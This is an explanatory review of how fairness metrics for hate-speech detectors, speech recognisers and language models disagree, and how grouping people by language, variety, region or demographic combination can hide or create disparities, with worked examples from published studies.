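Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five systems for detecting harmful text on cases in eleven languages. Sabadin and Harding are founders and executives of Tuteliq, which develops software to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations, and Kingston advises the company. They tested no Tuteliq product, but the paper argues for the kind of approach the company sells. The test cases and code are public, so others can check the numbers.

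The systems were a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three *guard models*, which are language models trained to classify messages as safe or unsafe. The guard models were PolyGuard and two versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each language had about 140 hateful messages without slurs or insults and about 900 harmless messages that resemble hate, such as replies that quote it to condemn it. In most languages, the guard models were tested on only a sample of the harmless messages.

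The base metric is the probability that a system scores a hateful message higher than a harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect system gets 1. The keyword list gives no scores, so its figures are the average of its accuracy on hateful messages and its accuracy on harmless ones.

| System | Average of nine languages | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
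| Keyword list | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| PolyGuard | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

The two larger guard models have the best average scores. All three guard models tie on worst-language score, at 0.54 on Hindi in Latin letters. The keyword list has the smallest gap between languages, but it is no better than guessing in any of them. The gap widened as the guard models improved because scores rose a lot in nine languages and barely changed in two.

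These scores don't show one difference between the two Qwen3Guard models at their actual settings. The larger model missed more hateful messages than the small one (63.4% vs. 49.7% in Arabic and 77.1% vs. 72.1% in Hindi), but it also flagged fewer harmless messages in both languages. Whether Arabic speakers are better off with the larger model depends on how much each kind of mistake matters to them.

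The conflict between error types is clearest in Hindi. All three guard models flagged a smaller share of harmless messages in Hindi than in any other language, and missed a larger share of hateful ones. If an auditor reported only false alarms, Hindi would look like the best-served language.

The results are limited because the guard models are built to judge requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech, and the messages come from templates rather than real posts. Simulations by Sabadin and colleagues also show that some gap would appear by chance even if the models worked equally well in every language.

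### Have accent gaps shrunk as speech recognition improved?

Metzger and colleagues tested 16 recognisers released between October 2021 and November 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set they tracked the gap in WER between the standard accent (mainstream US or southern British) and the worst-served minority accent. The average gap over the period ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented English.

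The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one, which covers accents of Britain and Ireland, the newest system (Meta's Omnilingual) had a gap of 9.2 points, the same as the average for the whole period. In the other, the best system for Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points.

They also measured how much WER rises when a newer system does worse than an older one, averaging the increase over every pair of systems where this happened. For Nkore-accented speakers reading short sentences, the average increase was 11.8 points on one list of sentences and 14.1 on another, compared with 2.3 and 2.7 for mainstream US English. The minority accent had the larger increase in all eight sets, and the difference was significant in six. The largest single increase was 65 points, from Whisper Large v2 to MMS, a Meta model designed to cover more than a thousand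 languages.

This is good evidence that newer systems aren't reliably better for minority accents, but weaker evidence that the gaps aren't shrinking. With only 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap has to be about −0.5 or stronger to be statistically significant, so a slow decline in the gaps could go undetected. One of the eight sets has 22 recordings, and its only standard speaker is one of the researchers. The systems also come from different organisations with different aims. Someone who needs to transcribe Nkore-accented English can keep using an older system that works better.

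The measure of backsliding also depends on scale. It uses percentage points of WER, and an accent with a WER of 30% has much more room to change than one near zero.

### An index of disagreement

Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, proposes a number for how much metrics disagree, the Fairness Disagreement Index. It has three steps:

1. Rescale each metric so that its lowest value among the groups becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.
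2. For each pair of metrics, average two things over the groups: the difference between the rescaled values (D) and the difference between the ranks that the two metrics give the group (R).
3. Average (D + R) ÷ 2 over all pairs of metrics.

The index is 0 when the metrics agree completely. Alsayed calculated it for two face-recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace, on a standard set of photos. The photos have no demographic labels, so the four groups are people whose names begin with A–F, G–L, M–R and S–Z. Over the thresholds listed, the index ranged from 1.10 to 1.14 for FaceNet and from about 0.99 to 1.05 for ArcFace. Alsayed interprets values above 1 as substantial disagreement.

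The paper's own example casts doubt on that interpretation:

| Group | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–F | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| G–L | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| M–R | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| S–Z | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

All three metrics put the groups in the same order, from best to worst served, so the index should be close to 0. It is 0.02 if accuracy is first converted into an error rate. The published formula omits this step, so the best-served group ranks at one end for accuracy and at the other for error rates, and the index comes to 0.91. The reported values near 1 may therefore mostly reflect that a higher value is better for accuracy but worse for error rates.

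The index also can't cover summary metrics such as the gap, which give one number for the whole system and so can't rank groups. It compares accuracy and error rates group by group, so it measures disagreement only between base metrics. The accuracies in the example are impossible, because a group with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 3% must have an accuracy between 95% and 97%, not 90%. The index has no fixed maximum. If two metrics rank the groups in exactly opposite orders, R is 2 with four groups and 5 with ten. Alsayed gives no confidence intervals and lists them as future work.

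A more established way to compare two rankings is *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) cites a tau of at least 0.9 between two versions of the Gini coefficient, so closely related metrics can agree very well. For the nine recognisers on Fair-Speech, tau is 0.61 between overall WER and the gap, and −0.22 between overall WER and the ratio. In that test, the more accurate systems tended to have smaller gaps and, more weakly, larger ratios.

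### Why the metrics disagree

A single outlying group can determine which system has the smaller gap, and an evaluator can check for this by leaving that group out. On accents, Whisper Small has a smaller gap than Large v3 (14.0 points against 15.4). Without Indian English, Large v3's gap falls to 9.4 and Small's stays at 14.0, so Small has the smaller gap only because of that group. The ratio is still lower for Small (3.2 against 3.7) because Large v3 makes so few errors on Canadian English.

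Systems that perform badly for everyone have little room to perform differently across groups, which is why wav2vec2, Ovis1.5 and the keyword list look fair. Although wav2vec2 has a better ratio than Qwen3-1.7B, no ethnic group has a reason to prefer it, because Qwen3-1.7B is better for every one of them.

When Kolluri and colleagues removed eight layers, error rates rose by 93% for Asian speakers and 87% for Black speakers, so the ratio between the two groups' rates fell. The gap between them grew, however, because the increases were 12.8 and 23.8 percentage points. The increase in points matters more to someone who has to correct the transcripts, because it determines how many extra words are wrong.

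A fairness metric computed only from false alarms cannot show that a moderation system misses most hateful messages in Hindi, or that a face-matching model fails to recognise most true matches. An evaluator has to measure both false alarms and misses in every group, and someone still has to decide how many wrongly flagged messages are as bad as one missed threat.

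## What changes when the same scores are grouped by language, variety or region?

Sorting the same people into different groups doesn't change the mistakes a speech recogniser makes for each of them. It can change the worst-group score, the gap and the macro average, even when the system, test and summary metric stay the same. In one common case, the direction of some of these changes can be predicted without looking at the data.

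### Splitting groups into smaller ones

A refinement splits the groups of a coarser partition, as when an evaluator replaces Arabic with Egyptian, Moroccan and other varieties. If the score for Arabic is the weighted mean of its varieties' scores, it lies between the lowest and highest of them, so at least one variety scores no higher than Arabic as a whole, and at least one scores no lower.

If the worst-served group is split, at least one of its parts scores as low or lower, so the worst-group score cannot rise. Likewise, splitting the best-served group cannot lower the best-group score, so the max-min gap cannot shrink.

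The between-group part of the entropy index also never shrinks, as Speicher and colleagues proved. With α = 2, it is proportional to the sum over groups of n_g(μ_g − μ)², where n_g is a group's size, μ_g its mean and μ the overall mean. When a group is split into parts h,

Σ n_h(μ_h − μ)² = n_g(μ_g − μ)² + Σ n_h(μ_h − μ_g)²

The left side is what the parts contribute, and the first term on the right is what the whole group contributed before. The last term is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative.

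The macro average has no such rule. In the table below, two groups of 100 people average 80 and 70. An evaluator splits the first group in three different ways, and its mean stays at 80 each time.

| First group | Worst-group score | Gap | Between-group index | Macro average | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not split | 70 | 10 | 0.0022 | 75.0 | 0.033 |
| 50 people at 80, 50 at 80 | 70 | 10 | 0.0022 | 76.7 | 0.029 |
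| 75 people at 76, 25 at 92 | 70 | 22 | 0.0044 | 79.3 | 0.062 |
| 75 people at 84, 25 at 68 | 68 | 16 | 0.0044 | 74.0 | 0.048 |

In the second row, the most awkward case, the two halves get identical service, so the split adds no information. The macro average still rises and the Gini coefficient falls, because both count every group once and the better-served people now make up two of the three groups.

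These rules hold only when the coarse score is a weighted mean of the finer ones. This is true of accuracy, weighted by test cases, and of WER, weighted by words spoken. It is also true of F1 calculated from pooled counts, where each group's weight is twice its true positives plus its false positives and false negatives.

Splitting a group by variety can raise the worst-group score under the metric in the eleven-language moderation test, which is the probability that a system scores a hateful message above a harmless one. Suppose a system gives a hateful message 0.9 and a harmless one 0.6 in one variety, and 0.5 and 0.2 in another. Each variety scores 1 because the system ranks its hateful message above its harmless one. If an evaluator merges the varieties, the hateful message at 0.5 falls below the harmless one at 0.6, and the merged group scores only 0.75.

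### Languages and regions cut across each other

If each variety belongs to one language, grouping by variety subdivides the language groups. Regions cut across languages, because people in one region speak several languages and many languages cross borders. The gap between the average score and the worst-off group's score can therefore be larger under either grouping, by language or by region.

Suppose equal numbers of people speak each of two languages in each of two regions. If a system scores 90 for everyone who speaks the first language and 60 for everyone who speaks the second, the gap is 30 points between languages and zero between regions. If it scores 90 throughout one region and 60 throughout the other, the gaps are reversed. Neither gap limits the other, but the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring combinations of language and region is always at least as large as both,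 because each language group and each region is made up of those combinations.

### The same answers in three groupings

SD-QA, a set of spoken questions from 2021, shows these effects in real scores. Faisal and colleagues had 255 people record questions in 24 varieties of five languages: eleven varieties of English, seven of Arabic, and two each of Bengali, Kiswahili and Korean. Google's speech service transcribed each question, and a question-answering model built on multilingual BERT, an early language model, looked for the answer. These systems are long out of date, but the paper gives results for each variety, so anyone can regroup them.

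In the *passage selection* task, the model picked the passage that contains the answer or indicated that there was none. In the *minimal answer* task, it marked the shortest piece of text that answers the question. Both tasks use F1 as the base metric.

The table groups the development-set scores by language, country and variety. A language's or country's score is the plain mean of its varieties' scores. There are 20 countries, counting Scotland as one. Kenyan users appear under both English and Kiswahili, and Indian users under both English and Bengali. The between-group index uses α = 2 and weights every variety equally.

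| Task | Grouping | Worst-group score | Gap | Macro average | Between-group index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage selection | 5 languages | 48.2 | 16.0 | 55.6 | 0.0054 |
| Passage selection | 20 countries | 48.2 | 17.4 | 56.8 | 0.0051 |
| Passage selection | 24 varieties | 48.0 | 17.6 | 55.9 | 0.0056 |
| Minimal answer | 5 languages | 33.3 | 15.1 | 41.7 | 0.0134 |
| Minimal answer | 20 countries | 30.9 | 20.4 | 40.1 | 0.0105 |
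| Minimal answer | 24 varieties | 30.0 | 21.3 | 39.6 | 0.0143 |

Grouping by variety gives the lowest worst-group score, the largest gap and the largest between-group index for each task, as it must, because each variety belongs to one language and one country. Grouping by variety instead of language raises the macro average slightly on passage selection and lowers it by about two points on minimal answers. English has the lowest minimal-answer score of the five languages and accounts for 11 of the 24 varieties, so it has more weight in the average over varieties than in the average over languages.

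Faisal and colleagues anticipated this problem and wrote that they would not average across all the languages, because English varieties are over-represented. But their summary table has a row for all languages together, and its averages, 55.9 and 39.6, are the means over the 24 varieties.

On both tasks, grouping by country gives a larger gap, while grouping by language gives a larger between-group index. Grouping by country separates Algeria and Morocco, which have the highest scores, from the other Arabic varieties, which widens the gap. But it also merges high and low scores within India and within Kenya, which lowers the between-group index, since that index depends on every group.

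Merging varieties by country hides differences within India. On minimal answers, Bengali speakers from Kolkata scored 48.8, while speakers of Indian English scored 31.0 in the south and 30.0 in the north. India as a whole scored 36.6, above the average for English. Northern Indian English is the worst-served variety in the data, but when the scores are grouped by country, the Philippines is worst served.

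Most of the disparity in this data is between languages. On passage selection, the largest gap between varieties of the same language is 5.4 points (in English), compared with 16.0 between languages, and the between-language index is about 95% of the between-variety index.

The population-weighted average is the same in all three groupings, at about 54 for passage selection and 38 for minimal answers. But this average counts some people twice, because the population figures that Faisal and colleagues use include the same 52.6 million Kenyans under both English and Kiswahili.

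### The Kiswahili result

The entropy index that Faisal and colleagues calculated and the gap disagree about which language has the most unequal service. These are the results for passage selection:

| Language | Gap between varieties | Index | Between-group part |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.4 | 0.082 | 0.00013 |
| Arabic | 2.6 | 0.076 | 0.00012 |
| Kiswahili | 1.2 | 0.089 | 0.00000 |
| Bengali | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.00070 |
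| Korean | 0.4 | 0.055 | 0.00001 |

Kiswahili has the worst index but a gap of only 1.2 points. Faisal and colleagues attribute its high index to a wide discrepancy between Kenyan and Tanzanian speakers, and the high indices of English and Arabic to their diverse dialects. Their appendix contradicts both explanations. A difference between Kenya and Tanzania would show up in the between-group part of the index, which is zero to five decimal places. On minimal answers it is 0.00018 out of 0.091, or 0.2%. For English and Arabic, the between-group part is also less than 0.2% of the passage-selection index.

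A more likely explanation is that the index mostly measures how often the system fails. Each passage is either right or wrong, and for benefits with only two possible values, the index depends only on the average. An index of 0.089 corresponds to success on 85% of questions, and Bengali's 0.043 to success on 92%.

Those rates are far above the F1 scores. Kiswahili's F1 of 56.9 would give an index of about 0.38 by the same formula, four times the published value, so the average benefit used in the index can't be the F1 in the results table. Perhaps the index counts correctly finding no answer as a benefit and F1 doesn't. This would also explain how Bengali can have the largest between-group part with a gap of one point.

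The countries differed more at an earlier stage, where the speech recogniser had a WER of 32.6% on Kenyan Kiswahili and 42.3% on Tanzanian. The between-group part was still only about 3% of the speech-recognition index, and most of the difference had disappeared by the time the system chose a passage. In the Kenyan recordings, WER differed more by age than it did between the two countries, at 47.7% for speakers aged 18 to 30 and 27.0% for those aged 31 to 45. But only seven people made those recordings, so these may be differences between individuals.

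The paper's text and tables don't always match:

| Figure | In the text | In the tables |
|---|---|---|
| WER, Kenyan Kiswahili | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| WER, Tanzanian Kiswahili | 49.1 | 42.3 |
| Speech-recognition index, Kiswahili | 0.1626 | 0.1115 |
| Speech-recognition index, English, general model | 0.00191 | 0.02456 |
| Speech-recognition index, English, localised models | 0.00086 | 0.02282 |

The last two rows compare Google's US English recogniser (the general model) with the versions Google offers for particular countries (the localised models). The localised models have the lower index in both the text and the tables, and Faisal and colleagues conclude that they distribute their benefits more fairly. The gap between the best- and worst-served varieties suggests the opposite, since it grew from under 6 points to over 8. The localised models lowered the macro-average WER from 12.2% to 11.4%,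 but WER for northern Indian English rose from 14.0% to 17.3%.

### Questions that differ between languages

Speakers of every variety of a language recorded the same questions, so scores for Kenyan and Scottish English are directly comparable. The questions differ between languages, so a gap of 16 points between Arabic and Korean may mean that the system is worse at Korean, that the Korean questions are harder, or both.

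The paper also reports scores for the original written questions, which show how much speech recognition costs in each language:

| Language | Written question | Spoken question | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.4 | 51.7 | 1.7 |
| Arabic | 65.0 | 64.2 | 0.8 |
| Bengali | 57.9 | 57.1 | 0.8 |
| Kiswahili | 69.2 | 56.9 | 12.3 |

On spoken questions, Kiswahili scores 5 points above English, but its speakers lose about seven times as much to transcription errors. By that measure, they are by far the worst served of the four groups.

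For Kenyan users, the comparison reverses. Their scores are 57.5 in Kiswahili and 51.3 in English, which makes Kiswahili look like the better-served language. However, speech recognition lowers their score by 11.7 points in Kiswahili and only 2.1 in English. The raw scores are the better guide to how often a user gets an answer, while the losses better indicate where the speech recogniser needs work. Neither shows whether the system is equally fair to the two languages, because the written scores also depend on the questions.

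Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard (2022), in *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?*, avoided this problem by using sentences that are translations of one another. They took 100 sentences in English, French, German and Spanish, blanked out one word in each, and asked 240 people to fill in the gaps. Each language had four equal groups of participants: native and non-native men, and native and non-native women. The base metric is the share of sentences for which a model's first guess was a word that someone in the group had given.

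XLM-R's average scores differ by at most 4.0 points across the four languages and at most 4.4 across the four demographic groups. Across the sixteen combinations of language and group, they differ by up to 12.6 points, from 11.4 for non-native men in French to 24.0 for native women in German. Of the four groups, non-native women match the model best in English, at 20.0, and worst in German, at 13.1. The three models in the study are old and rarely guessed the same words as people did, but the example shows that gaps can be small when scores are grouped by language or demographic group alone and much larger when they are grouped by both.

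### Gaps measured against a reference variety

Many studies of dialects compare each variety with a standard one instead of comparing the best group with the worst. Faisal, Ahia and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale in *DIALECTBENCH*. They collected existing datasets for ten text tasks, covering 281 varieties. They then sorted the varieties into 40 clusters using Glottolog, a database of the world's languages and how they are related. One cluster includes Hindi and Fiji Hindi. In each cluster, they picked a representative, usually the variety with the most data and the most speakers.

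Their measure is a relative gap. If S(u) is the score on the reference variety and S(v) the score on another variety,

gap = (S(u) − S(v)) ÷ S(u)

A gap of 20% means that the variety scores a fifth below the reference, and a negative gap means that it scores higher. Faisal, Ahia and colleagues calculated the gap in three ways. The first two use the same system, trained only on English data, and change the reference from English to the cluster's representative. The third keeps the representative as the reference but trains the system on data from the cluster. These are the averages over clusters, in per cent:

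| Task | Trained on English, compared with English | Trained on English, compared with representative | Trained on cluster data, compared with representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing sentences | 34.0 | 15.7 | 26.4 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 27.4 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Finding names | 31.7 | 22.3 | −28.6 |
| Classifying topics | 22.4 | 12.5 | −1.9 |

Changing only the reference cuts the average gap by 30% to 76%, depending on the task, and changes which cluster looks worst. In sentence parsing, Arabic has the largest gap (50.8%) when the reference is English. When each cluster is compared with its own representative, the English cluster, which includes African American English and Singlish, has the largest gap (34.2%). Its representative is standard English, the variety the system was trained on, whereas the Arabic varieties all do badly, including their representative.

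In Kurdish topic classification, the gap is 74.2% against English and 60.6% against the variety chosen to represent Kurdish. After training on Kurdish data, it is −61.3%, meaning that the representative variety now falls behind. Faisal, Ahia and colleagues attribute such large changes mainly to the uneven quality of the available training data.

The relative gap also has no lower limit, but it can't exceed 100%. If two varieties score 63 and 5, the gap is 92% when the first is the reference and −1,160% when the second is. The name-finding results include a gap of −1,162.7% for the Sorbian languages of eastern Germany, which helps explain the task's negative average of −28.6%. That average therefore doesn't mean that non-standard varieties usually do better.

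Faisal, Ahia and colleagues warn that neither the average over varieties nor the population-weighted average is enough alone, and they report both for each cluster, with the minimum score and the standard deviation. Their test also includes the transcribed SD-QA questions, which the model must answer from a given passage, as in the minimal answer task. With other models and training data, the worst-served variety changes from northern Indian English to Tanzanian Swahili, whose best score is 63.5, compared with 77.9 for Saudi Arabic.

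Comparing groups with a reference group can reveal a disparity that the max-min gap among them misses. *EnDive* (2025) tested the language model GPT-4o-mini on questions in Standard American English and five other varieties: African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. On school mathematics problems, the model scored about 89% in Standard American English and between 32.6% and 35.5% in the other five. The gap among those five was under 3 points, so an evaluator who left out Standard American English would have found almost no disparity.

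That disparity also depended on the instructions. When the testers asked the model to reason step by step, all five varieties rose to between 89% and 92%, level with the standard or slightly ahead. On logic questions, scores were 12 to 14 points below the standard, and step-by-step reasoning didn't reduce the gap for African American English. On programming tasks, the five varieties scored 100% and the standard about 94%. An average over these tasks would combine gaps in opposite directions.

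Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, found more consistent results for African American English. They had a language model rewrite exam questions from Standard American English and tested seven models on both versions. Every model did worse on the rewritten questions in every subject area. On social science questions, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.1% for GPT-4 and from 57.5% to 51.1% for Mistral, a much smaller model. Mistral's drop is less than half of GPT-4's, but a speaker of African American English would still get 20 more correct answers per hundred from GPT-4. Some of the drop could come from the rewriting, though 93.7% of questions kept their meaning when Zhou and colleagues converted them back.

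Models sometimes do better on a national variety than on the standard one. *MMA-ASIA* (2025) tested speech models on questions about Asian cultures, read by synthetic voices with standard and national accents. Qwen did better with the national accent than with standard English for six countries, and Gemini did for five. The gain for a Japanese accent was 3.6 points. The paper suggests that the accent gives the model a clue about which culture the question concerns. With standard English as the reference, the gaps for those countries are negative.

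### Recent speech models, variety by variety

Current results also depend on how the scores are grouped, and the ranking of one pair of models reverses. *DialectS2S* (2026) tested speech models that hold conversations in English and four Chinese varieties. An AI model graded their replies from 1 to 5.

| Variety | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.60 | 4.22 |
| Mandarin | 4.65 | 4.45 |
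| Sichuanese | 3.12 | 3.51 |
| Cantonese | 3.26 | 4.24 |
| Tianjin | 3.11 | 2.30 |
| Average of all five | 3.75 | 3.74 |

The two models have almost the same average over the five varieties. If an evaluator groups by language and averages the four Chinese varieties, MiniCPM-o-4.5 looks fairer. Its gap between English and Chinese is 0.60, against 1.07 for Qwen2.5-Omni, and its worst-group score is slightly higher (3.63 against 3.54). Grouped by variety, Qwen2.5-Omni looks fairer, with a gap of 1.54 against 2.15 and a worst-group score of 3.11 against 2.30. The comparison by variety is closer to what users experience, because they speak particular varieties. The paper's own model, trained for these dialects, scores at least 4.28 on all five varieties, but its makers also built the test.

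*PolySpeech-100* (2026) measures how well models understand speech in more than 100 languages and dialects. Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.0% on Mesopotamian Arabic, 94.1% on Modern Standard Arabic and 78.1% on North Levantine Arabic. The mean of the three is 90.1%, the same as the model's score for Tosk Albanian and far above its 74.9% for Amharic. North Levantine alone is much closer to Amharic than to the other two Arabic varieties.

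The smaller model gpt-audio-mini has a gap of 40 points among the same three varieties, from 88.1% for Modern Standard Arabic to 48.1% for North Levantine. Mesopotamian Arabic's relative gap to Modern Standard Arabic is 22% for gpt-audio-mini and −4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Modern Standard Arabic is also an odd reference because, as Faisal and colleagues note, nobody speaks it natively.

The SD-QA questions are still in use, but the headline results no longer show the varieties. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024), a test of voice assistants, includes 553 of them in eleven English accents. Most assistants did about equally well on Australian, British and US accents and noticeably worse on Indian and Philippine ones. But the main results table, including its overall score, uses only the US recordings. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), the technical report for a new voice model, gives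 a single "Overall" figure for VoiceBench, which doesn't show how well the model handles any particular accent.

The labels also changed. The original dataset has a Scottish group and one from the south-eastern United States. VoiceBench labels the American group "United States". It has no Scottish accent but lists a United Kingdom one, which is probably the same recordings under a broader name. A score for a few speakers from one region can therefore be mistaken for a score for a whole country.

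Chen and colleagues also found that real accented speech lowered scores more than synthetic accents did. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found that two recent speech models transcribe six English accents about equally well, with WERs between 5.8% and 9.1%, but its recordings are synthetic, so the gaps between real speakers may be larger.

Which accent a model handles worst depends on the model, even within Britain. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested speech recognisers for banking assistants on four groups of speakers: Scottish, southern English, other British and non-British. With one version of Nvidia's Nemotron, Scottish speakers had a word error rate (WER) of 17.4%, among the lowest of the four groups, and the gap between groups was 2.3 points. With a version of Qwen3-ASR that processes speech in chunks, Scottish speakers had a WER of 22.2%, and the gap was 9.4 points. If the evaluators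 had merged Scottish speakers into "other British", much of the Qwen3-ASR gap could have disappeared. Fine-tuning Nemotron lowered its overall WER from 18.2% to 16.1% and its gap to 1.5 points.

Grouping scores by broad region obscures such differences. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) reports that most recognisers have a WER of about 30% on English from Nigeria, South Africa and Ghana, and about 24% on English from East and North Africa. This 6-point gap is much smaller than the gap between systems, which ranged from under 15% for the Sahara models to over 60% for GPT-4o.

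A system's rank can also change when evaluators group speakers by something other than language or place. When Ginjala and colleagues tested nine recognisers, Qwen3-1.7B had the lowest ratio between the worst- and best-served accents, at 1.82, but only the fourth lowest between ethnic groups, at 3.03. The two comparisons use different recordings, which may explain part of the change.

Testing on equal amounts of data for each variety prevents the pooled average from being dominated by varieties whose recordings were easier to collect. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) has ten hours of speech for each of six Chinese dialects and six English accents, though the division into six of each was still a choice.

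## Can the choice of groups hide a disparity or create one?

The choice of groups can hide a disparity or create one. A label such as "Asian" or "Arabic" hides a disparity when a system serves some of the people it covers much worse than others. A comparison between men and women can show a gap that has little to do with gender if the men and women in the test also differ in other ways.

### Fair to each group, unfair to the combination

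Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an extreme example of hiding. A population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a program approves all the Black men and white women and nobody else. These are the approval rates:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
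| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor finds no gap when comparing men with women or Black people with white people. Among the four combinations of race and gender, the gap is 100 percentage points. Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

The choice of groups can hide a disparity without anyone intending it. Ghosh and colleagues found an example in their model that predicts who will pass the bar exam. The model wrongly predicted failure for 0.63% of the women who passed and 1.74% of the men, so women look better served. But the rate for Black women was 3.87%, more than twice the 1.49% for white men. The gap was 1.1 points between the sexes, 1.6 points between white and non-white candidates, and 6.3 points across the eight combinations of sex and race.

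According to the review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common algorithms for removing bias often satisfy a fairness constraint on each attribute separately but leave substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of attributes.

### What broad race categories conceal

A single attribute can also be too coarse. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, studied 418,000 visits to the emergency department of a Boston hospital. Patients could describe themselves as "Asian" or choose a narrower category, such as "Asian – Chinese". This gave 26 narrow groups within four broad ones: Asian, Black, Hispanic/Latino and white.

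They tested five risk scores, including three models they trained to predict whether a patient would be admitted, would die or need intensive care, or would return within three days. For each outcome and each of four base metrics, they compared the metric's standard deviation across the four broad groups with its average standard deviation across the narrow groups inside each broad group. The variation inside the broad groups was larger in 9 of the 12 cases, and sometimes more than twice as large.

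Small groups have noisier scores, which alone could produce this result. To check, Movva and colleagues reduced the broad groups to the size of the narrow ones and found the same result in the same 9 cases. Part of the variation arises because some of the study's metrics, such as the area under the precision-recall curve, tend to be higher for groups in which the outcome is more common. For example, Brazilian patients were admitted less often than white patients as a whole, and the model missed a larger share of their admissions. But the narrow groups also differed on a metric that measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk.

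The study measures how much scores differ between groups, but it doesn't measure how many patients those differences affect. About 80% of patients gave only a broad category, and Movva and colleagues treated the patients in each broad category as another narrow group. The 586 Portuguese patients therefore count as much as the 117,403 who said only that they were white. The narrow categories also overlap, since the list includes both "Colombian" and "South American".

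### A gap that belongs to something else

Fair-Speech, the dataset behind several of the speech results above, shows how the choice of groups can create a disparity. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (*Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, 2024) paid 593 people in the United States to record voice commands in their own words and report their age, gender, ethnicity, income and first language. Whisper Small had a WER of 13.3% for men and 5.2% for women. Its WER was 12.5% for people aged 31 to 45 and 5.1% for people aged 46 to 65, although voices change little in middle age.

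The gender gap probably comes from the mix of speakers. Whisper Small had a WER of 17.0% for Black speakers and between 4.5% and 8.0% for every other ethnic group, and Veliche and colleagues point out that far more of the Black speakers' recordings came from men than from women. Suppose the recogniser had a WER of 17% for every Black speaker and 5% for everyone else, whatever their gender, and that 150 of the 272 men and 30 of the 321 women were Black. Men would have an average WER of 11.6% and women 6.1%, a 5.5-point gap due entirely to the difference in ethnic mix.

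*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* reanalysed the dataset with three other recognisers: Whisper Medium and two versions of wav2vec 2.0. It reproduced the published pattern, then compared only groups that differed in one attribute and matched on all the others, such as men and women of the same age band, ethnicity, income band and first language. In these comparisons, the gaps by age and gender were no longer statistically significant, but the gap for Black speakers and the advantage for white speakers remained.

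The reanalysis also explained an odd result in the original data, where recognisers did better on people whose first language wasn't English. Among native English speakers, only Black speakers had a clearly higher WER than the other groups.

The evidence that speech recognition works less well for Black speakers is strong, because the gap appears with all three recognisers and remains after matching. The evidence that gender makes no difference is weaker. Even if every Black speaker in the dataset were a man, the mix of ethnic groups alone would give men a WER of only about 12.8% with Whisper Small, below the published 13.3%. Black men may have a higher WER than Black women. The matched test averages over many combinations of attributes, so it could dilute a gap that exists in only one ethnic group. Women had a much higher WER than men for some combinations and a much lower WER for others.

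Matching also uses up speakers quickly. The published categories are four age bands, two genders, seven ethnic groups, three income bands, and native or non-native English. That makes 336 combinations for 593 people, an average of fewer than two people per combination.

Searching for the worst of many tiny groups is unreliable because it tends to turn up whichever one happens to include a few people whose speech the system transcribes badly. For Whisper, the worst was a group of Native Hawaiian speakers, although it transcribed Native Hawaiians as a whole much more accurately than Black speakers. The entire dataset has only 22 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander speakers. According to the reanalysis, such extreme results are easy to mistake for real ones because a large difference needs fewer speakers to reach statistical significance.

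### Where the map is cut

Regions pose an extra difficulty because an evaluator can draw their boundaries almost anywhere. Suppose six equal-sized towns lie along a road, and a service is right 90% of the time in towns 1, 2, 5 and 6 but 60% of the time in towns 3 and 4.

| Regions | Scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 | 90, 60, 90 | 30 |
| 1, 2–3, 4–5, 6 | 90, 75, 75, 90 | 15 |
| 1–3, 4–6 | 80, 80 | 0 |

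Geographers call this the *modifiable areal unit problem*, in which results can change with the size of the areas and the position of their boundaries. Subdividing regions never narrows the gap, as the last section showed, and *Fair Spatial Indexing* (2023) proves a similar rule for a score based on how accurate predicted probabilities are in each neighbourhood. But the regions in the first two rows of the table overlap without either set subdividing the other, so either set could have the larger gap.

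A developer can exploit the choice of groups. *Sailing in the location based fairness bias sphere* (2022) describes techniques that steer a model's training towards a chosen fairness result without lowering its overall performance. The paper tests them on crop monitoring in the United States and palm oil plantation mapping in Indonesia.

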